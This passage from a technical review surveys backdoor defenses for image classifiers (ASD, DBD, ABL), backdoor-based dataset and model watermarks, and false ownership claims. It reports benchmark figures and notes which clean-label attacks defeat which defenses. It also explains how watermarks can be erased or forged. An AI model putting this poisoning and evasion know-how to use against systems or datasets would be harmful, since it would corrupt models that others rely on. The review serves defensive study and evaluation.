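| WaNet (slight warping) | 93.6 / 99.9 | 93.1 / 1.7 | 91.4 / 0 | 84.1 / 2.2 | 71.3 / 6.7 | 90.4 / 98.6 |
| Input-aware (a trigger for each image) | 94.2 / 100 | 93.2 / 1.3 | 91.6 / 100 | 93.4 / 5.1 | 82.8 / 4.2 | 89.3 / 98.1 |
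| Refool (reflections) | 93.8 / 98.2 | 93.5 / 0 | 91.5 / 0.5 | 82.7 / 1.3 | 86.2 / 3.6 | 92.1 / 86.1 |
| Clean-label | 94.4 / 99.9 | 93.1 / 0.9 | 90.6 / 0.1 | 86.6 / 1.3 | 86.4 / 9.5 | 90.2 / 92.8 |

ASD was more consistent than DBD. DBD often reached a lower ASR but failed completely against the input-aware attack. Gao and colleagues blame DBD's second step, which trains the final layer on every label, including the poisoned ones. DBD also failed against two attacks on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and against one on a 30-class subset of ImageNet. ASD's average ASR was 0.1 percent on GTSRB and 0.3 percent on the ImageNet subset.

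Gao and colleagues tuned the settings of ABL and the two repair methods separately for each attack and reported the best result, but they used the same settings for ASD and DBD throughout. This gave ABL and the repair methods an advantage in the comparison, since a real defender could not tune for an attack without knowing what it was.

On CIFAR-10, ABL took 3,200 seconds, ASD 9,990 and DBD 45,850. On the ImageNet subset, DBD took 223,100 seconds (about 62 hours), while ASD took seven and a half hours. ABL also appears to need a search for good settings, which its times do not include. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes ABL's main setting as sensitive to the attack, because networks learn different triggers at different speeds.

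### What ASD needs from the defender

DBD and ABL need no trusted images, but ASD starts from 100. That is far fewer than the repair methods use, but ASD can fail if it has too few. With one trusted image per class, the ASR was 99.1 percent for the blended attack and 99.7 percent for WaNet. With five per class, it was at most 10.4 percent in the four attacks tested.

The seeds also have to be almost entirely clean. ASD still worked when up to three of the 100 were poisoned. With four, the attack success rate rose to 99.9 percent for the blended attack and 98.9 percent for the clean-label attack, though the BadNets and WaNet attacks still failed.

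A defender therefore can't pick the seeds from the suspect dataset without checking them. In the example of 2,500 poisoned images, about a third of the images labeled "airplane" are poisoned, so ten random picks from that class would include three or four on average. A person can check the seeds by eye, but a clean-label image with a faint trigger could pass inspection.

Taking the seed images from another dataset avoids this problem. Gao and colleagues used 100 ImageNet images to prepare the network for CIFAR-10, and ASD then reached a BA above 92 percent with an ASR of at most 3.5 percent. This variant may be more practical, but they tested it on only four attacks.

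ASD, DBD and ABL also require full control of training, so they help only users who train the network themselves.

### Adaptive attacks and later tests

Gao and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks against ASD. In the first, the attacker trains a clean model and uses it to find a trigger that should make the loss on poisoned samples fall slowly, which would defeat the meta-split. This attack had an ASR of 99.8 percent without a defense and 1.4 percent with ASD. At its strongest setting, its ASR was above 99 percent against both ABL and DBD. The second attack uses a trigger that gives poisoned samples features similar to the target class, and its ASR under ASD was 1.5 percent.

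An earlier adaptive attack against DBD had achieved an ASR of only 1.02 percent. Both teams suggest that a trigger designed on the attacker's model loses much of its effect when the defender trains a new network. However, the attackers in these tests did not run the defense while designing the trigger, so stronger adaptive attacks may be possible.

Later attacks succeeded against ASD, apparently without targeting it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the older defenses alongside their own in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. Their defense adds a small side branch to absorb the backdoor, then removes the branch after training. They had an interest in showing weaknesses in the alternatives, but they are not part of Xia's group and used newer attacks. The table gives the ASR in percent for ResNet-18.

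| Test | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of ten attacks | 28.22 | 21.15 | 20.52 |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus (clean-label) | 41.73 | 73.58 | 92.23 |
| CIFAR-10, PCBA (clean-label) | 62.45 | 87.14 | 92.29 |
| CIFAR-100, average of five attacks | 39.33 | 70.89 | 55.00 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 0.89 | 0.21 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-100, Blended | 1.42 | 99.70 | 92.84 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 1.53 | 96.07 | 42.67 |

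ASD's poor average on CIFAR-10 comes entirely from Narcissus and PCBA, since it kept the ASR below 7 percent against the other eight attacks. ASD stopped two older clean-label attacks, so correct labels alone do not explain why it failed against these two. One likely reason is that the newer attacks' poisoned samples fit their class well enough to have a low loss from the start, so ASD puts them in the clean pool.

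The CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret. The dataset has 100 classes with 500 training images each. A 10 percent poisoning rate adds 5,000 poisoned samples to the target class, so about nine in ten images in that class are poisoned. ASD's class-by-class warm-up then has to find the few clean ones.

ASD may also have had too few seeds. Zhu and colleagues report giving it 100 images, or 0.2 percent of the training data. If they kept that share for CIFAR-100, each class had one seed. In the original paper's test with one seed per class, ASD stopped BadNets but not the blended attack or WaNet. The CIFAR-100 figures are therefore weaker evidence against ASD than the two CIFAR-10 failures.

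Zhu and colleagues also measured training time on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. Ordinary training took 1,052 seconds, ASD 8,858 and DBD 13,691. They object that methods that split the data treat some images as poisoned even when none are, which lowers accuracy. In ASD's own test on clean CIFAR-10, the drop was small, with a BA of 93.8 percent.

Baoyuan Wu, a co-author of DBD, and his colleagues also found weaknesses in ABL and DBD. Against a clean-label attack, none of the 500 samples ABL set aside to unlearn were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5 percent, but all 500 were when it was 10 percent. By contrast, DBD's ASR usually rose with the poisoning rate, probably because more poisoned samples got past its filter.

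*SoK* (2025), a review of 183 defense papers with more than 3,000 new experiments, found that how well defenses work varies substantially with the test setup. It also criticizes the literature for reporting too little about how much computation defenses need and how they behave when there is no attack.

### Skip connections and finished models

For users who receive a finished model, Xia's group tried a different approach. *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022), by Sheng Yang, Yiming Li, Yong Jiang and Xia, examines skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. With a factor γ that controls the strength of the connection, the output of layer i is

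z_i = f(z_{i−1}) + γ·z_{i−1}

Here f is the layer's usual computation, and γ is 1 in an ordinary ResNet. Yang and colleagues first lowered γ during training, which barely affected the backdoor. This is consistent with attacks also working on networks without skip connections, such as VGG. But lowering γ in a model that already had a backdoor, especially in certain layers, could make ASR fall faster than BA.

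The defense plants its own backdoor to find the layer where the attack success rate (ASR) falls most sharply. It then cuts that layer's skip connection in the suspect model and fine-tunes the layer on clean images equal to 10 percent of the training set. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the ASR of BadNets from 96.96 to 0.31 percent and benign accuracy from 92.02 to 89.08 percent. Fine-tuning the same layer without cutting the connection left the ASR at 96.73 percent.

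Cutting the connection without fine-tuning reduced the ASR to zero, but BA also fell to 14.30 percent, barely better than guessing among ten classes, so this result is weak evidence about backdoors. The traffic-sign dataset provides better evidence, because the same cut left BA at 97.61 percent there while reducing the ASR of BadNets to 0.65 percent. Wu and colleagues later suggested that skip connections may amplify a backdoor's signal, but they call their observations preliminary.

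The idea came partly from *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), a paper on adversarial examples that Xia wrote with Dongxian Wu, Yisen Wang and others. Attackers make these examples by following gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect the prediction. The team weakened the gradients that pass through the layers' usual computation, so that those from the skip connections counted for more. The resulting images fooled other networks more often. The backdoor paper instead interrupts attacks at the skip connections.

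### Does adversarial training help or hurt?

Adversarial training is the standard defense against adversarial examples. At each step, the defender makes small changes to the training images that cause the network to misclassify them, then trains it to classify them correctly. This might seem to stop backdoors too, since a network that small changes don't affect should also resist a small trigger.

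Several researchers have instead found that making a model robust to some adversarial attacks may make it more vulnerable to backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites work from 2020 onward on this effect, including a paper by Weng and colleagues. A possible explanation is that adversarial training discourages the network from using faint details that a small change could erase. A bold trigger survives such changes, so the network may rely on it more.

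In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), by contrast, adversarial training kept a backdoor's success rate at 5 percent or less on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The backdoor worked every time after ordinary training on poisoned data. MNIST is much simpler than CIFAR-10, so this result may not hold for photographs.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022), Xia and his co-authors argue that how well adversarial training protects against backdoors depends on which alterations it covers. They varied the type and size of the alterations and found that training on spatial ones, which move parts of the image instead of recoloring pixels, gave notable protection against common patch-based attacks. This fits the group's earlier finding that a BadNets square loses much of its effect when it moves by a few pixels.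 They also propose a hybrid strategy and report satisfactory results against different kinds of backdoor.

This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since robustness to one kind of change may not extend to another. But matching the training to the trigger isn't always enough. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tests Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is a type of adversarial perturbation. On three networks trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the models much more resistant to ordinary adversarial examples but did not lower Grond's ASR.

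## Backdoors as proof of ownership

Many public datasets carry licenses that allow research but forbid commercial use, and an owner usually can't tell whether a company has trained a model on one anyway. Xia's group has used backdoors to find out. The owner poisons a small share of the dataset, as BadNets does, before releasing it and keeps the trigger secret. If a suspect model later responds to the trigger, that is evidence someone trained it on the dataset. The planted behavior is called a backdoor watermark, and the check is called dataset ownership verification.

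The idea first appeared in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a workshop paper with Xia as corresponding author. A fuller version went online in September 2022 and came out in IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security in 2023. By then the group had already criticized the method in a successor paper at NeurIPS 2022.

### Testing a suspect model

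In the fuller version, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, poisoned 10 percent of the training data. To test a suspect model, the owner takes 100 new images from outside the target class and submits each one with and without the trigger. P_w is the probability the model gives the target label with the trigger, and P_b is the probability without it. The test compares two hypotheses:

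H₀: P_w = P_b + τ

H₁: P_w > P_b + τ

The margin τ, which they set at 0.2, keeps a slight reaction to the trigger from counting as evidence. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference exceeds the margin by more than variation between images would explain. If so, the owner rejects H₀ and concludes that the model was trained on the marked dataset.

In an invented example, a suspect model gives the target label a mean probability of 0.02 without the trigger and 0.90 with it. The difference of 0.88 exceeds the margin of 0.2 by 0.68. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25 across the 100 images, the test statistic is 0.68 / (0.25/√100) = 27.2, and the p-value is practically zero. For an unmarked model with means of 0.02 without the trigger and 0.03 with it, and the same standard deviation, the statistic is (0.01 − 0.2) / 0.025 = −7.6, and the p-value is practically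 1.

The trigger doesn't have to work every time. Li and colleagues show that the test succeeds if

√(m−1)·(W − β − τ) > t·√(W − W²)

Here m is the number of images, W is the share of triggered images that receive the target label, β is an upper limit on P_b, and t is the cutoff for the chosen significance level. With m = 100, β = 0.05, τ = 0.2 and a 5 percent significance level, a W of about 33 percent is enough. Someone trying to hide the use of the dataset therefore has to remove most of the watermark.

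On CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the trigger raised the target label's probability by 0.72 to 0.99 in marked models, with p-values of 10⁻²³ or less. The team also checked for false alarms by testing the trigger on an unmarked model and a different trigger on a marked model. In both cases, the probability barely changed and the p-value was 1. The workshop paper had reported no test on unmarked models, so it could not show that the method does not falsely flag them.

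The watermark lowered accuracy on images by at most 1.4 points. The method also worked on text and graphs, although accuracy on one set of Reddit graphs fell from 51.6 to 45.0 percent in the worst case. When a model returns a label without probabilities, the owner needs a different test, which gives weaker evidence, with some p-values on ImageNet between 0.01 and 0.02.

### Scattering the wrong answers

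Every model trained on the marked dataset contains the backdoor, including models whose developers had permission. Anyone who discovers the trigger can make those models give the target label. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to the group's own method in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*. The watermark they proposed in that paper still makes a model misclassify triggered images, but the wrong labels vary, so an attacker can't choose which one the model gives.

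They measure this variety as dispersibility. For each true class j, let P⁽ʲ⁾ be the shares of its triggered images that receive each possible label, and let N_j be the number of those images. With N images in total, the dispersibility is

D_p = (1/N)·Σ N_j·H(P⁽ʲ⁾)

H is entropy, which is zero when all the labels are the same and largest when every label is equally common. With ten labels, the maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30. If a model labels every triggered cat "airplane", cats contribute nothing to D_p. On CIFAR-10, BadNets had a D_p of 0.

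The poisoned-label version gives each triggered training image a random label, and it reached a D_p of 2.25. The clean-label version is harder to spot. It keeps the correct labels and uses optimization to alter the images, so that a network trained on them should be both wrong and uncertain about triggered images.

Uncertainty replaces D_p here because D_p is calculated from label counts and so has no useful gradient. The substitute is imperfect, since a model could spread its probability almost evenly over ten classes and still give "airplane" a slightly higher probability every time, which would leave D_p at zero. The clean-label version reached a D_p of only 1.26, not far above the 1.01 of Sleeper Agent, a targeted clean-label attack.

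Without a target label, the owner tests whether the trigger lowers the probability of the correct label by more than a margin of 0.25. In one control, an unrelated trigger lowered that probability by 0.19 in a model with the clean-label watermark. A test without a margin might have counted this as a match.

The poisoned-label version lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.7 points on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The clean-label version lowered it by 5.5 and 7.7 points, respectively.

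### A watermark without planted errors

The 2022 paper called its watermark harmless. *Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Xia also co-wrote, argued that no backdoor watermark can be harmless. Even if an attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives, the trigger still makes the model misclassify images that an ordinary model would classify correctly, which puts the people who rely on it at risk.

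Their alternative is to make the marked model correctly classify images that other models get wrong. The owner first trains an image transformation that changes a picture's style so much that ordinary models no longer recognize the object, although its true label stays the same. Unmarked models correctly classified only 13 percent of the transformed images on CIFAR-10 and 6 percent on Tiny ImageNet.

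The owner then faintly alters 10 percent of the training images, leaving their labels unchanged. The owner optimizes these alterations so that a network trained on the dataset learns to recognize the transformed images but does not improve equally on other unusual styles. The released dataset contains none of the transformed images, which would be easy to spot.

In the final test, a marked model should be nearly as confident about a transformed image as about the original. A small gap is evidence of the mark, whereas the two earlier methods require a large one. The table compares the watermarks on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to a label for ordinary and altered images, using the target label in the first row and the correct label in the others.

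| Watermark | Accuracy (%), unmarked → marked | Gap in marked model | Gap in the two controls | p-value for marked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted (BadNets with a line trigger) | 92.1 → 91.9 | 0.98 | 0.001 or less | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Untargeted, poisoned labels | 92.5 → 90.6 | 0.76 | 0.03 or less | 10⁻³⁶ |
| Untargeted, clean labels | 92.5 → 87.0 | 0.61 | 0.19 and 0.02 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Domain watermark | not compared → 90.9 | 0.04 | 0.79 and 0.80 | 10⁻⁵⁴ |

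Guo and colleagues' main comparison includes no unmarked model, so it doesn't show how much the domain watermark reduces accuracy. Accuracy was within one point of BadNets on both datasets, which suggests the reduction is small. The evidence of ownership was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶, because a model that classifies only 59 percent of ordinary images correctly can't do much better on transformed ones.

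This design creates a different risk of false alarms. A model might recognize the transformed images because it trained on a much larger and more varied collection, even if it never trained on the protected dataset. The controls used ordinary models trained on the same small benchmarks, so they don't rule this out. An owner accusing the developer of a large modern model would first need to show that comparable models fail to recognize these images.

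### Watermarks and backdoor defenses

Someone who suspects a watermark can use backdoor defenses against it. In Li and colleagues' tests of the targeted version, fine-tuning weakened the watermark but usually left enough to detect, and pruning removed it only with a large loss of accuracy. Anti-backdoor learning, however, identified the marked samples in both image datasets, but not in text or graphs.

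Other training-time defenses may work at least as well. ASD, the group's own defense, reduced the ASR of BadNets and the blended attack to under 2 percent, far below the roughly 33 percent the ownership test requires in the example above. A developer who uses such a defense only for safety could therefore erase the evidence unintentionally.

The untargeted and domain watermarks also survived fine-tuning and pruning. The domain watermark may be harder for training-time defenses to find because it has no trigger tied to a wrong label.

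### Proving that a model was stolen

A thief can also take a finished model, either by copying its files or by training a new model to imitate its answers. Backdoor watermarks often don't survive imitation. In *MOVE*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with a BadNets watermark that worked on every triggered image. When they trained a new network to imitate that model without using the original training data, the trigger worked in the copy only 3.84 percent of the time.

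An existing alternative, dataset inference, looks for features a model has learned from its owner's private data, but it can mistake independently trained models for stolen ones. When Li and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10, the method flagged each as stolen from the other, apparently because networks learn similar features from similar datasets.

The group's solution began with *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (2021), presented at AAAI 2022. The owner repaints some of the training photographs in the style of an oil painting and keeps their labels. The style is an "external feature", one that the original dataset doesn't contain. The owner trains one model with the repainted images and another without them, then trains a small classifier to distinguish the two models. A hypothesis test checks whether this classifier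 consistently groups the suspect model with the one trained with the repainted images.

The conference version needs the suspect model's files because its classifier examines gradients. MOVE, the extended version published in a journal in 2025, can also work from the probabilities a model returns. It can't work from labels alone, because the method avoids planting unusual labels.

Li and colleagues tested MOVE against six kinds of theft, from direct copying to training on a model's outputs. It detected all six on CIFAR-10 and on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, and it did not flag the independent models as stolen. The weakest result had a p-value of about 10⁻³. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 2 points on ImageNet. An independent model trained on paintings would be a harder control, because it might have learned the style from its own training data.

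*Holmes* (2025) found that MOVE failed to verify ownership when the owner had fine-tuned a pretrained model instead of training one from scratch, probably because the pretrained model's existing knowledge interfered with learning the new style. This is a serious limitation, since many developers now start from a pretrained model.

Another line of work makes the model's watermark harder to remove. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023), an ICCV paper from Xia's group, starts from the observation that small changes to a marked model's weights can be enough to erase the watermark. If w is the list of weights and v a small change to them, training tries to minimize

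L_clean(w) + α·max L_mark(w + v)

L_clean is the error on ordinary images, L_mark is the error on watermark images, and α sets how much the watermark counts. At each step, the method finds the small change that damages the watermark most, then adjusts the weights so that the watermark survives it. This watermark was the most robust in 17 of 18 removal tests. One removal method still erased most of it when the watermark images were altered versions of ordinary images, but was much less effective when they were unrelated images.

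Xia and his co-authors had used the same min-max idea in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). Their method finds the small change to the weights that most increases the error on adversarial examples, and training against that change helps the model's robustness carry over to new images.

Watermarks can also be used to test methods for explaining a model's predictions. *What Do You See?* (2020) checked whether seven such methods highlight a backdoor's trigger, and only one identified whole triggers with high confidence. At ICLR 2024, Mengxi Ya, Xia and others refined this kind of test with a watermark that little besides its exact trigger activates, because the correct explanation is unclear when similar patterns also activate the backdoor.

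### Watermarking recorded voices

Dataset watermarks for classifiers rely on a fixed list of labels. Speaker verification has no such list, because customers enroll their voices only after the developer has trained the model. *CBW* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the group's earlier attack on speaker verification as a watermark, using a separate trigger sound for each cluster of similar voices.

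The owner uses 20 clusters, each with a quiet tone as its trigger. A single trigger tied to every speaker worked badly. On one dataset, three versions of it succeeded in less than 25 percent of trials with one enrolled speaker.

To test a suspect system, the owner compares the 20 tones with 20 unenrolled voices, and repeats this 60 times with different enrolled speakers. Suppose the system never accepts an unenrolled voice but accepts a tone in five trials. If tones and voices were equally likely to be accepted, the chance that all five acceptances would be tones is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, which is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The test works even if the system returns only "accept" or "reject".

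With one enrolled speaker, marked models accepted at least one tone in 55 to 97 percent of trials. The test detected every marked model, and no control came close to triggering a false alarm. The equal error rate (the error rate when a system is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject people equally often) rose by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. For one model it almost doubled, from 2.8 to 5.5 percent.

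The objection to planted errors is especially strong here because banks use speaker verification to control access. A legitimate user of the dataset could end up with a system that accepts a tone as a customer's voice. Li and colleagues do not include this risk in their list of limitations.

### What a positive test proves

A p-value of 10⁻⁸⁷ makes it almost certain that the tested model responds to the trigger. It is not the probability that the test would wrongly flag an independent model, because the calculation covers variation between images, not between models. To estimate that false-alarm rate, an owner would have to try the trigger on many independent models, and the published controls cover only a few network designs.

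The tests also assume an honest accuser. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used adversarial examples as false evidence that a model had been stolen. Their attacks always succeeded against schemes that fit their general description, including in a test on Amazon's Rekognition service. The study covers claims to models, so it does not directly test the three dataset watermarks. But a dishonest dataset owner could try something similar by finding a pattern that pushes many models toward one label and presenting it as a secret trigger.

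*Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) examines whether it is feasible to counterfeit dataset watermarks that tie a trigger to a target label. If someone other than the owner can find a second trigger that passes the ownership test, two people could claim the same dataset.

Registering the trigger with a trusted third party before releasing the dataset would help against counterfeits made later. But an accuser could still register an adversarial pattern that works on models in general, so a court or arbitrator should also test the trigger on models known to be independent. *FIT-Print* (2025) instead proposes a model fingerprint designed to resist false claims.

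If the owner registered the trigger early and independent models are unaffected by it, a positive test is strong evidence that the suspect model was trained on the marked data. The developer may still have obtained the data in a larger collection without knowing where it came from, or may have had a license. A negative result is weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on the data, since the developer could have removed the watermark.
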